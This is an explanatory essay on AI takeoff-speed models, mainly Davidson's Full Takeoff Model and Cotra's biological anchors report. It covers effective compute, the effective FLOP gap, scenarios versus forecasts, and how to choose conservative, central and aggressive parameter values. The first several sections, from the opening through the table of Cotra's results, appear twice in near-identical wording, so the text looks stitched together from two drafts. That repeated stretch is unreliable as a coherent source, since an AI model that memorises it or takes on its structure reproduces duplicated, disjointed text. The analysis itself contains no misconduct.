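# Constructing conservative, best-guess and aggressive scenarios in AI takeoff models

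## What a takeoff model calculates and what the three scenarios are for

An AI takeoff model calculates how fast AI capabilities grow as AI approaches and passes human ability. The speed matters separately from the date when AI reaches human ability. If AI takes fifteen years to go from handling a fifth of the world's mental work to handling all of it, governments and companies can watch the early systems, find out what goes wrong and adjust. If it takes ten months, they will mostly have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. Nobody knows the inputs to these models well, so modellers often report a conservative case with a slow takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive case with a fast takeoff.

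The main example here is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Tom Davidson designed it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the research group Epoch AI turned it into code. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff time as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish it within a year if they prioritised it. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of every human who does it.

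Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. 5% seemed too low because one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% seemed too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. Workers receive about half of world output, which is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth something like 10 trillion dollars a year.

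Both milestones concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In a separate January 2023 post, Davidson guessed that capabilities would go from the first milestone to the second in about three years, while deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks, provided the AI does what its developers intend. Takeoff time also differs from an AI timeline, which is the date when AI reaches some level. Two people can both expect full automation in 2040 but disagree about whether AI will reach the 20% milestone in 2028 or 2039.

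### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's basic calculation measures progress through takeoff in effective compute. Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms get more out of each step, so effective compute multiplies the physical computation by the efficiency of the software relative to 2020 algorithms. If software is ten times as efficient as it was in 2020, one physical FLOP counts as ten.

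Two quantities on this scale do most of the work:

- **AGI training requirements** are the computation that developers would need, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Davidson's best guess was 10^36 FLOP.
- **The effective FLOP gap** is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. Davidson put the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP, which makes the gap a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten). He thought anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, on weak evidence from brains and earlier AI systems.

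This approach assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new kind of algorithm, which no amount of computation could replace, will not accept computation as the unit of measurement, and so will not accept any estimate made in it.

For the speed, Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

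effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a continuous growth rate is the rate at which a logarithm rises. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) also add, because they are base-10 logarithms. If software improves tenfold and spending rises tenfold over five years, while hardware doesn't improve, effective compute rises a hundredfold, which is one OOM from software plus one from spending.

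Davidson expected software efficiency to grow at about 31% a year once the world recognised AI's economic potential. FLOP per dollar and global spending on chips would each double about every three years, which is roughly 23% a year. The total is 77%, and dividing by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) gives a third of an OOM a year. Hardware progress would then quicken somewhat, which brings the figure to about 0.4. There is also a temporary extra source of growth, because a developer can use a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. While that share is rising, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year; once it reaches its ceiling, the rate falls back to 0.4. Davidson took 0.5 as the average over the whole gap:

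4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs per year = 8 years

Halving the gap more than halves the time needed to cross it. In Davidson's calculation, the rising share of chips quickly covers about 1 OOM, and slower sources have to cover the rest. Shrinking the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 therefore cuts what the slower sources must cover from about 3 OOMs to about 1. Crossing the 2 OOM gap takes two to three years.

The 8-year figure is now mostly outdated, because effective compute has grown faster than it assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Davidson's inputs implied 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in software efficiency, which roughly tripled each year instead of rising 30%. A 10.7-fold rise is slightly more than 1 OOM, so at that pace the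 same 4-OOM gap would take about four years to cross.

### What the Full Takeoff Model adds

Davidson said the simple sum gives the answer for a world in which developers only demonstrate their AI systems and never put them to work. The FTM drops that restriction and recalculates the speed at every step instead of fixing it in advance.

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. This share rises from 20% at 10^32 FLOP to 100% at 10^36 FLOP. The simulation then updates software, hardware and spending, and repeats the process.

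In the model, spending on chips and research rises over time, and it rises faster after a "wake up" point, which Davidson placed at the moment when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

The FTM also accounts for research getting harder, using a semi-endogenous growth model from economics in which progress depends on all the research done so far. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. But each doubling requires spending as much again as everyone has ever spent, so steady progress needs ever larger budgets. These refinements and a few additional bottlenecks lengthen the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12, still without counting any work done by AI.

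Suppose AI then takes over half of all research tasks. The human researchers move to the other half, where they can put twice the effort into each task, and AI at least keeps pace on its own half, so output at least doubles. AI may soon do far more on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit total output. In Davidson's simplified version, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, with his best guess for the strength of the bottleneck, by at most the cube of that number. The range is 2 to 8 for half the tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters, which explains why most of the acceleration comes late.

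Faster research produces more effective compute, which lets AI automate more research. In the full takeoff model (FTM), this loop is limited because part of the research depends on inputs that neither human nor AI thinking can replace, such as laboratory equipment and computing power for experiments. The loop still shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. With best-guess values for all inputs, takeoff in the FTM lasts about 5 years.

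### Scenarios, forecasts and distributions

Those 5 years come from one run with one chosen value for every input. The result is a *scenario*, a conditional statement that takeoff lasts 5 years if the inputs have these values and the equations are right. The run provides no information about how likely those values are.

A *forecast* is a claim about probability. For example, Davidson put about 60% on takeoff lasting less than five years, assuming that AI progress contains no sudden jumps. A *distribution* assigns probability across all possible takeoff times, so a reader can derive any number of forecasts from it. Davidson obtained one by running the FTM many times on randomly drawn inputs, and its median was about 3 years. The best-guess scenario's 5 years is therefore not the middle of the model's own results, and anyone who quotes it as "the FTM's forecast" has confused a scenario with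 a forecast.

The confusion is common, and detailed stories make it more likely. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a path to superintelligence in detail. Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, asked one of its authors whether readers should take the story as plausible, as most likely or as the median outcome. These are different claims. A story can be more likely than any other equally detailed story and still be very unlikely to come true, because it contains so many details.

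Three scenarios without probabilities also cannot show how uncertain someone is. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that because well-informed people continue to disagree, the rest of us should spread our probability over a wide range of dates instead of committing to an early or a late one. Someone who takes that advice may still want scenarios for purposes other than expressing uncertainty.

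The best-guess scenario is meant to show how takeoff happens in the model. Every input has a known value, so a reader can follow software, hardware and spending year by year and see which is contributing most to AI progress at any point. A chart of percentiles doesn't show this, because the run with the median takeoff time may not be the run with the median software progress.

The conservative scenario helps to bound the results by showing which assumptions a slow takeoff requires. Experimenting with the FTM, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that AGI would take at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. People who expect a slow takeoff could still be right, but they would also have to believe that AGI requires about that much compute or more.

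The aggressive scenario bounds the results from the other side and is a natural way to stress-test a plan. For example, a plan might rely on learning from the failures of weaker AI systems before dangerous ones exist. Davidson points out that AI capable of giving a clear warning probably arrives after the 20% mark, and AI capable of killing everyone probably arrives before the 100% mark. The time available to learn is then shorter than the takeoff time, so if takeoff lasts a year, there are only months to learn.

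Slow scenarios are also useful for testing plans. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, gave an example about arrival dates in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). If transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, she said, a funder can make specific bets on the institutions and technical designs that are likely to matter. If it were at least 40 years away, working with high school students would look relatively more attractive. She also said the decision depended on whether the early case had a probability in the tens of percent. A stress test can show that a plan fails in some scenario, but someone still has to judge whether that scenario is likely enough to justify preparing for it.

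### Where the three labels come from

Davidson took much of his framework from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates when developers could afford the computation to train transformative AI. Cotra defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. She used biological quantities, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation training would require. Her estimate was very uncertain, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

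The three labels are already there. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, lists among its materials her "best guess, conservative, and aggressive forecasts", all built on one spreadsheet template. A later critique, *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, collects the results from the final part of her report:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
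| Probability of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability of transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | about 2090 | 2050 | about 2040 |

Each column summarises a distribution with its own median and its own chance of an early or late arrival. Cotra called the outer dates her "most conservative plausible median" and "most aggressive plausible median", meaning she could imagine a reasonable person, perhaps herself after more thought, settling on either as their median. The conservative date is 40 years later than the best guess, while the aggressive date is only 10 years earlier.

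Readers have disagreed about how much probability lies between the conservative and aggressive scenarios. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats them as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median. A commenter on the critique objected that Cotra's range is not a formal confidence interval. The commenter's reading of "plausible" seems better to me.

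## What a takeoff model calculates and what the three scenarios are for

An AI takeoff model calculates how fast AI capabilities grow as AI approaches and passes human ability. The speed of takeoff matters separately from its date. If AI goes from handling a fifth of the world's mental work to handling all of it over fifteen years, governments and companies can watch the early systems, find out what goes wrong and adjust. If the same change takes ten months, they will mostly have to rely on what they prepared beforehand. The inputs to these models are uncertain, so modellers often report three cases: a conservative case with slow takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive case with fast takeoff.

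The main example here is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Tom Davidson designed it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the research group Epoch AI turned it into code. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson measured takeoff time as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. The percentages weight each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of every human who does the task.

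Davidson admits that the 20% starting line is fairly arbitrary. 5% seemed too low because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% seemed too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth something like $10 trillion a year.

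Both milestones concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In a separate January 2023 post, Davidson guessed that capabilities would go from the first milestone to the second in about three years, while deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks, provided the AI does what its developers intend. Takeoff time also differs from an AI timeline, which is the date when AI reaches some level. Two people can agree that full automation will arrive in 2040 and still disagree about whether AI will reach the 20% milestone in 2028 or 2039.

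### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's basic calculation measures progress through takeoff in effective compute. Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms achieve more with each step, so effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the software's efficiency relative to 2020 algorithms. If software is ten times as efficient as it was in 2020, one physical FLOP counts as ten.

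The end point is the artificial general intelligence (AGI) training requirements, meaning the computation developers would need, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10^36 FLOP, compared with 10^32 FLOP for AI that can perform 20% of these tasks. The ratio between the two is the effective FLOP gap, here 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs). He thought anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs was plausible, based on weak evidence from brains and earlier AI systems.

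This approach assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new kind of algorithm, which no amount of computation could replace, will reject both the estimate and the use of computation as the unit of measurement.

For the speed, Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

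effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a continuous growth rate is the rate at which a logarithm rises. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are also logarithms, so they add too. If software improves tenfold and spending rises tenfold over five years while hardware stays the same, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two OOMs.

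Davidson expected software efficiency to grow at about 31% a year once the world recognised AI's economic potential. FLOP per dollar and global spending on chips would each double about every three years, which is roughly 23% a year. The total is 77%, and dividing by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) gives a third of an OOM a year. Hardware progress would then quicken somewhat, which brings the figure to about 0.4. There is also a temporary extra source of growth, because a developer can use a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. While that share is rising, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year; once it reaches its ceiling, the rate falls back to 0.4. Davidson took 0.5 as the average over the whole gap:

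4 OOMs ÷ 0.5 OOMs per year = 8 years

Halving the gap more than halves the time needed to cross it. In Davidson's calculation, the rising share of chips quickly covers about 1 OOM, and slower sources cover the rest. Cutting the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 therefore reduces the slower sources' portion from about 3 OOMs to 1. Crossing the 2-OOM gap takes two to three years.

The 8-year figure is now mainly of historical interest because effective compute has grown faster than Davidson expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in software efficiency, which roughly tripled each year instead of rising 30%. A 10.7-fold rise is slightly more than 1 OOM, so at that pace the same 4-OOM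 gap would take about four years to cross.

### What the Full Takeoff Model adds

Davidson described the simple sum as the answer for a world in which developers demonstrate their AI systems but never put them to work. The FTM drops that assumption and recalculates the speed at every step.

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. This share rises from 20% at 10^32 FLOP to 100% at 10^36 FLOP. The simulation then updates software, hardware and spending, and repeats.

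In the model, spending on chips and research grows faster after a "wake up" point, which Davidson set at the moment when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

Research also gets harder. The FTM uses a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which progress depends on all the research done so far. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling requires spending as much again as everyone has spent so far, so steady progress requires ever larger budgets. With these refinements and a few additional bottlenecks, but still no help from AI, the best-guess takeoff lengthens from 8 years to about 12.

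Then AI systems start to contribute. Suppose they take over half of all research tasks. Human researchers move to the other half, where they can put twice the effort into each task. If AI at least keeps pace on its own half, output at least doubles. AI may soon do far more on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit total output. In Davidson's simplified version, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, with his best guess for the strength of the bottleneck, by at most the cube of that number. The range is 2 to 8 for half the tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters.

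Faster research produces more effective compute, which lets AI automate more research. The FTM limits this loop by assuming that some research inputs, such as laboratory equipment and computing power for experiments, can't be replaced by more thinking. Even so, the loop shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. With best-guess values for all inputs, the FTM gives a takeoff of about 5 years.

### Scenarios, forecasts and distributions

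The estimate of 5 years comes from one run with one chosen value for each input. It is a *scenario*, a conditional statement that takeoff lasts 5 years if the inputs have these values and the equations are right. The run provides no information about how likely those values are.

A *forecast* states how probable an outcome is. Davidson made one when he put about 60% on takeoff lasting less than five years, assuming AI progress contains no sudden jumps. A *distribution* assigns probability across all possible takeoff times, so a reader can derive many forecasts from it. Davidson obtained a distribution by running the FTM many times on random inputs, and its median was about 3 years. The best-guess scenario's 5 years is therefore not the model's median result, and quoting it as "the FTM's forecast" confuses the output of a single scenario with a forecast.

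*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a path to superintelligence in detail. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked Lifland, who co-wrote it, whether readers should take the story as plausible, as most likely or as the median outcome. These are different claims, and readers often confuse them, especially when a story is detailed. A story can be more likely than any other equally detailed story and still be very unlikely to come true, because it contains so many details.

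Three scenarios without weights also cannot show how uncertain someone is. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that because well-informed people continue to disagree, most readers should hold a broad distribution over dates rather than commit to an early or a late one. Someone who takes that advice may still want scenarios for purposes other than expressing their uncertainty.

The best-guess scenario is meant to show how takeoff happens in the model. Every input has a known value, so a reader can follow software, hardware and spending year by year and see which contributes most at any point. A chart of percentiles doesn't show this, because the run with the median hardware progress may not be the run with the median software progress.

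The conservative scenario helps bound the results by showing what assumptions a slow takeoff requires. When Davidson experimented with the FTM, he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that AGI would take at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. People who expect a takeoff that slow may still be right, but to get one from the model they would probably have to accept that assumption too.

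The aggressive scenario sets the other bound on the results and is also the natural stress test for a plan. For example, a plan might rely on learning from the failures of weaker AI systems before dangerous ones exist. Davidson points out that AI capable of giving a clear warning probably arrives after the 20% mark, and AI capable of killing everyone probably arrives before the 100% mark. The time available to learn is then shorter than the takeoff time, so a one-year takeoff would leave only months.

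Slow scenarios can also test plans. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, said that if transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, a funder can make specific bets on the institutions and technical designs that are likely to matter. If it were at least 40 years away, working with high school students would look more attractive. But she also said that the decision depended on whether the early case had a probability in the tens of percent. A stress test can show that a plan fails in some scenario, but someone still has to judge whether that scenario is likely enough to justify preparing for it.

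### Where the three labels come from

Davidson took much of his framework from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates when developers could afford the computation to train transformative AI. Cotra defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. She estimated the computation needed for training from biological quantities (the "anchors"), such as the computation that a human brain performs. Her uncertainty about the amount needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

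The three labels are already there. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, lists among its materials her "best guess, conservative, and aggressive forecasts". A later critique, *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, collects the results from the final part of her report:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
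| Probability of transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | about 2090 | 2050 | about 2040 |

Cotra called the outer dates her "most conservative plausible median" and "most aggressive plausible median". Each is the median of a distribution that she thought a reasonable person might hold. The conservative date is 40 years later than the best guess, while the aggressive date is only 10 years earlier. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the report, she described the estimates as "very much in flux".

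Readers have disagreed about how much probability lies between Cotra's outer dates. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats them as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median. A commenter on the critique objected that the range is not a formal confidence interval. Cotra's wording favours the commenter, since calling a view "plausible" means that it is defensible but doesn't give it a percentage.

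Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted rough bounds from the report rather than a precise date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he argued that readers could step back from most of the details because we would probably reach even some of the more extreme milestones this century. He titled a follow-up post "'Biological anchors' is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines". A later result has called the early bound into question. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030, ten years before Cotra's aggressive median of 2040. That date is still compatible with her aggressive distribution, which gave a 45% probability by 2036, but it would have surprised anyone who took 2040 as the earliest date worth planning for.

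Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's terms when he reworked her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which has its own "aggressive" and "best guess" versions. Davidson then applied the terms to single parameters, so in his report the returns to software research and the effective FLOP gap each have a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. He also uses "aggressive" to mean that takeoff is fast, whereas Cotra uses it to mean that AI arrives early.

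An assumption that shortens takeoff can also delay AGI. Lower AGI training requirements tend to shorten takeoff and bring AGI forward. But suppose AGI requirements stay fixed and the gap between them and the requirements for AI that can do 20% of tasks narrows. Takeoff gets shorter, but the 20% AI becomes harder to build, so it arrives later and has less time to speed up research, which delays AGI. When Davidson tried this in the FTM, cutting takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three. A narrow gap is therefore an aggressive assumption about takeoff speed but a conservative one about when AGI arrives.

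## Choosing a slow, central and fast value for each parameter

Every uncertain parameter in a takeoff model needs three values before anyone can run the scenarios. A modeller can choose them by the same procedure each time:

1. List the evidence that bears on the parameter.
2. Turn each item into an estimate or a bound, and record which it is.
3. Choose a central value that fits the estimates and respects the bounds.
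4. Choose the slow end and the fast end, with a separate reason for each.
5. State how much probability lies beyond each end.

The effective FLOP gap is a good parameter to practise on. Davidson ranks it second only to AGI training requirements in influence on takeoff speed, and the evidence about it is weak and conflicting.

### Evidence on the effective FLOP gap

The gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to AGI. In 2022 the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under 12 OOMs short of AGI if AGI needs 10^36. Davidson thought that a run 300 times larger would still not produce AI that could do 20% of tasks, so takeoff couldn't start before about 10^27 FLOP, and the gap had to be under 9 OOMs.

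Davidson used language models to estimate the gap in two ways. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 100 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson included another factor of three for better algorithms, which makes about 2.5 OOMs in total. After using both models, he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, a gap of about 5 OOMs. He also arrived at 5 OOMs by comparing different tasks. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of future GPT models, and in his extrapolation the easiest benchmark reached 90% some 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson lowered this to 3 because newer training methods get more out of extra computation, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than a set of language tests.

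Evidence from brain size points to a smaller gap. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He guessed that this would be enough to go from performing under 20% of tasks to performing nearly all of them. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times more training data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation, or 2 OOMs. He calls the extrapolation heroic, which is fair, since the studies compare people whose brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten.

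The horizon length of a task is roughly how long an AI must work on it before anyone can tell whether it did well. If ten-second tasks are enough to train AI for the first 20% of the economy, but the last tasks require training on month-long projects, each piece of feedback for those last tasks takes over 100,000 times as much computation, which alone makes the gap more than 5 OOMs.

The difficulty of partly automating a job, however, is a reason to expect a smaller gap between the 20% and 100% marks. An AI might write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan, but somebody still has to produce that plan. If employers find such arrangements too much trouble until AI can do nearly the whole job, AI will reach the 20% mark only shortly before the 100% mark.

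In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gave each item a weight from 1 to 5. The table shows those weights beside the simpler figures from his summary.

| Evidence | Gap in the summary (OOMs) | Gap in the full report (OOMs), with weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirements and the limits of existing AI | under about 9 | bounds only (weights 5 and 3) |
| How AI capabilities vary with training computation | about 5 | about 5 between domains (4); about 5 within one domain (3) |
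| How abilities vary with brain size | about 2 | 2 to 3 for humans (3); about 3 for animals (2) |
| Horizon length | over 5 | over 5 (2) |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | smaller | smaller (4) |
| **Overall** | **about 4, range 1 to 8** | **about 4** |

The full report has higher figures for brain size because AI can be very good at some tasks long before it is good at others. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

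Davidson says a weighted average of adjusted versions of these figures helped him choose 4. The five unadjusted numerical entries average 4.2, counting "over 5" as 5, and the difficulty of partial automation is a reason to go slightly lower. The central value also depends on how much compute the modeller assumes AGI needs. Davidson's best guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, and rises to 5 or 6 if it needs 10^38 or more.

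### Averages and lower bounds

One of Davidson's reviewers argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this averaging is a mistake, because several of the items are lower bounds and lower bounds should be combined by taking the largest. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, and the average of 3.5 is too low.

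The reviewer counts brain size as a lower bound because it reflects only how much intelligence a task demands of people. Tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines compared with people, and AI should need more computation to overcome both kinds of difficulty than to overcome one. The reviewer also rejects most evidence from within a single domain. AI passed the best humans at the board game Go while it was still useless for most jobs, so the computation it needed to get from amateur to champion is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

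Some of the bounds might add together. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train. If the hardest language task is 4 OOMs above the easiest, and tasks that need trial-and-error training like AlphaStar's require another 4, the full gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

Davidson accepted part of this. In the full report, he marks several figures as "greater than" and warns that they probably underestimate the gap. But his central value is hard to reconcile with those figures. He describes one item as a soft lower bound of 4 OOMs, and 4 is also his best guess. If 4 is the median, a modeller can have at most 50% confidence in that bound.

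The reviewer's rule is too strict, however, when the bounds are guesses. Picking the largest of several uncertain bounds tends to pick one that is too high. Davidson gave horizon length a weight of only 2 because he doubted the concept was useful, yet under the reviewer's rule it could decide the answer by itself. A compromise is to give each bound a probability. Someone who is 40% sure that horizon length makes the gap larger than 5 OOMs should put at least 40% of their probability above 5. They can keep 4 as a central value, but they can't treat 6 or 7 as a remote possibility.

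If the reviewer is right, Davidson's gap is too small, and takeoff in his model should be slower. The reviewer still thought a much faster takeoff was quite possible, because new algorithmic tricks could produce sudden progress that the model can't represent.

### What the ends of the range mean

Davidson wrote that he "wouldn't be surprised" by a gap of 1 or 8 OOMs. For the growth of world spending on AI chips, where his central value is 22% a year, he wrote that he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. Despite the similar wording, a fair amount of probability could lie outside the range for the gap, because he still finds its endpoints believable, while little should lie outside the range for chip spending, because he finds values beyond it hard to believe.

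The simulations do not account for this difference. In a footnote to the version of his summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson notes that sampled values never fall outside the conservative-to-aggressive range. The only exception is AGI training requirements, which he draws from Cotra's distribution. He acknowledges that these limits make extreme results rarer, but he thinks he also overestimated how strongly the parameters move together, which makes extreme results more common.

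Setting a hard limit implies that no evidence could persuade the modeller of a value slightly past it, and the evidence for most parameters is far too thin to justify that. The 10th and 90th percentiles are usually better ends for the range, leaving a 10% chance that the true value lies below it and a 10% chance that it lies above. A colleague can then express disagreement as a probability, for example by saying that the chance of a gap above 8 OOMs is 25%.

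Hard limits are still useful where they follow from logic. The gap can't be negative or larger than the distance between existing AI and AGI. Percentiles have to fit inside such limits, and checking this can expose a mistake. If 8 OOMs is the 90th percentile and the evidence rules out anything above 9, then a tenth of the probability must lie between 8 and 9 OOMs. A modeller who finds that implausible should lower the 90th percentile or question the bound.

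The low and high values also each need their own evidence. For growth in spending on hardware research, Davidson chose a central value of 17% a year. He set the low end at 8% because research fields often grow that fast in ordinary times, and demand for better chips would be very high in this scenario. He set the high end at 35% because American space research grew at about that rate in the 1950s and 1960s from a small base, whereas chip research is already a large field. Someone who disagrees can dispute either comparison, which they couldn't do if he had simply used 17% plus or minus ten points.

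### Spacing the values and choosing the middle

Davidson's range for hardware research, 8% to 35% around a central 17%, is nearly symmetrical by ratio, since the low value is about half the central one and the high value is about double. In percentage points the range is uneven, extending 9 points below the central value and 18 points above it. His range for the growth of software spending, 15% to 40% around a central 25%, is also nearly symmetrical by ratio, with a factor of about 1.6 on each side.

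Ratios suit quantities that must be positive and that people might misjudge by some factor, while differences suit quantities that could be zero or negative, or that move within a narrow band. The choice matters most when a range covers several orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap, for example, ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million. The midpoint by ratio is 4.5 OOMs, close to Davidson's best guess, but the midpoint by difference is a factor of 50 million, or 7.7 OOMs, which is almost the slow end. Measuring the gap in OOMs avoids this problem because equal steps in OOMs are equal ratios.

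"Best guess" is ambiguous too. It could mean the mode (the most likely value), the median (the value with half the probability on each side) or the mean (the probability-weighted average). These are the same when a distribution is symmetrical, but most distributions for takeoff parameters are asymmetrical.

Davidson's conservative, best-guess and aggressive values for the returns to software research are 0.8, 1.25 and 5. His sampling puts half the probability between the first two values and half between the last two, spread evenly on a log scale within each range. The best guess is therefore the median. The mean is about 1.9, because the upper range extends much further from the best guess, and using the mean in the central scenario would make takeoff noticeably faster. The mode depends on the scale, since the probability is densest at 0.8 on a linear scale but every value between 0.8 and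 1.25 ties for most likely on a log scale.

The median is usually the best choice for the central value. It stays the same whether the modeller thinks in ratios or differences, and the modeller can easily test it by asking whether they would bet equally on either side of it. A modeller who wants the mean, perhaps to estimate the expected cost of a policy, should calculate it from the model's results, because putting the mean of every input into the model does not generally produce the mean result.

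### A second parameter: the returns to software research

Economists write the returns to software research as *r*. Two growth rates are enough for an estimate:

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of cumulative research

For the numerator, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months until 2020, which means efficiency grew by 52% a year. For the denominator, he used Tamay Besiroglu's counts of people publishing in three fields, which suggested that research inputs grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives about 2.5. Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, because researchers get quick feedback on image classification and would get much less on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

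Both of these decisions could have gone differently. If research inputs grew by 42% a year, *r* would be 1.24 before halving and 0.62 after. This test is rough because it combines progress in one field with growth in another, and Davidson thought 42% was probably too high. But 0.62 is below the conservative end of his range, 0.8, and reaching it takes no unusual assumptions.

A low value matters because the model behaves differently above and below *r* = 1, and Davidson's conservative value is below 1 while his best guess is above it. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers, running on a fixed stock of chips, take a year to double all the software research ever done. If *r* is above 1, software efficiency more than doubles, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so they finish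 in under a year. Progress keeps speeding up until returns worsen. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

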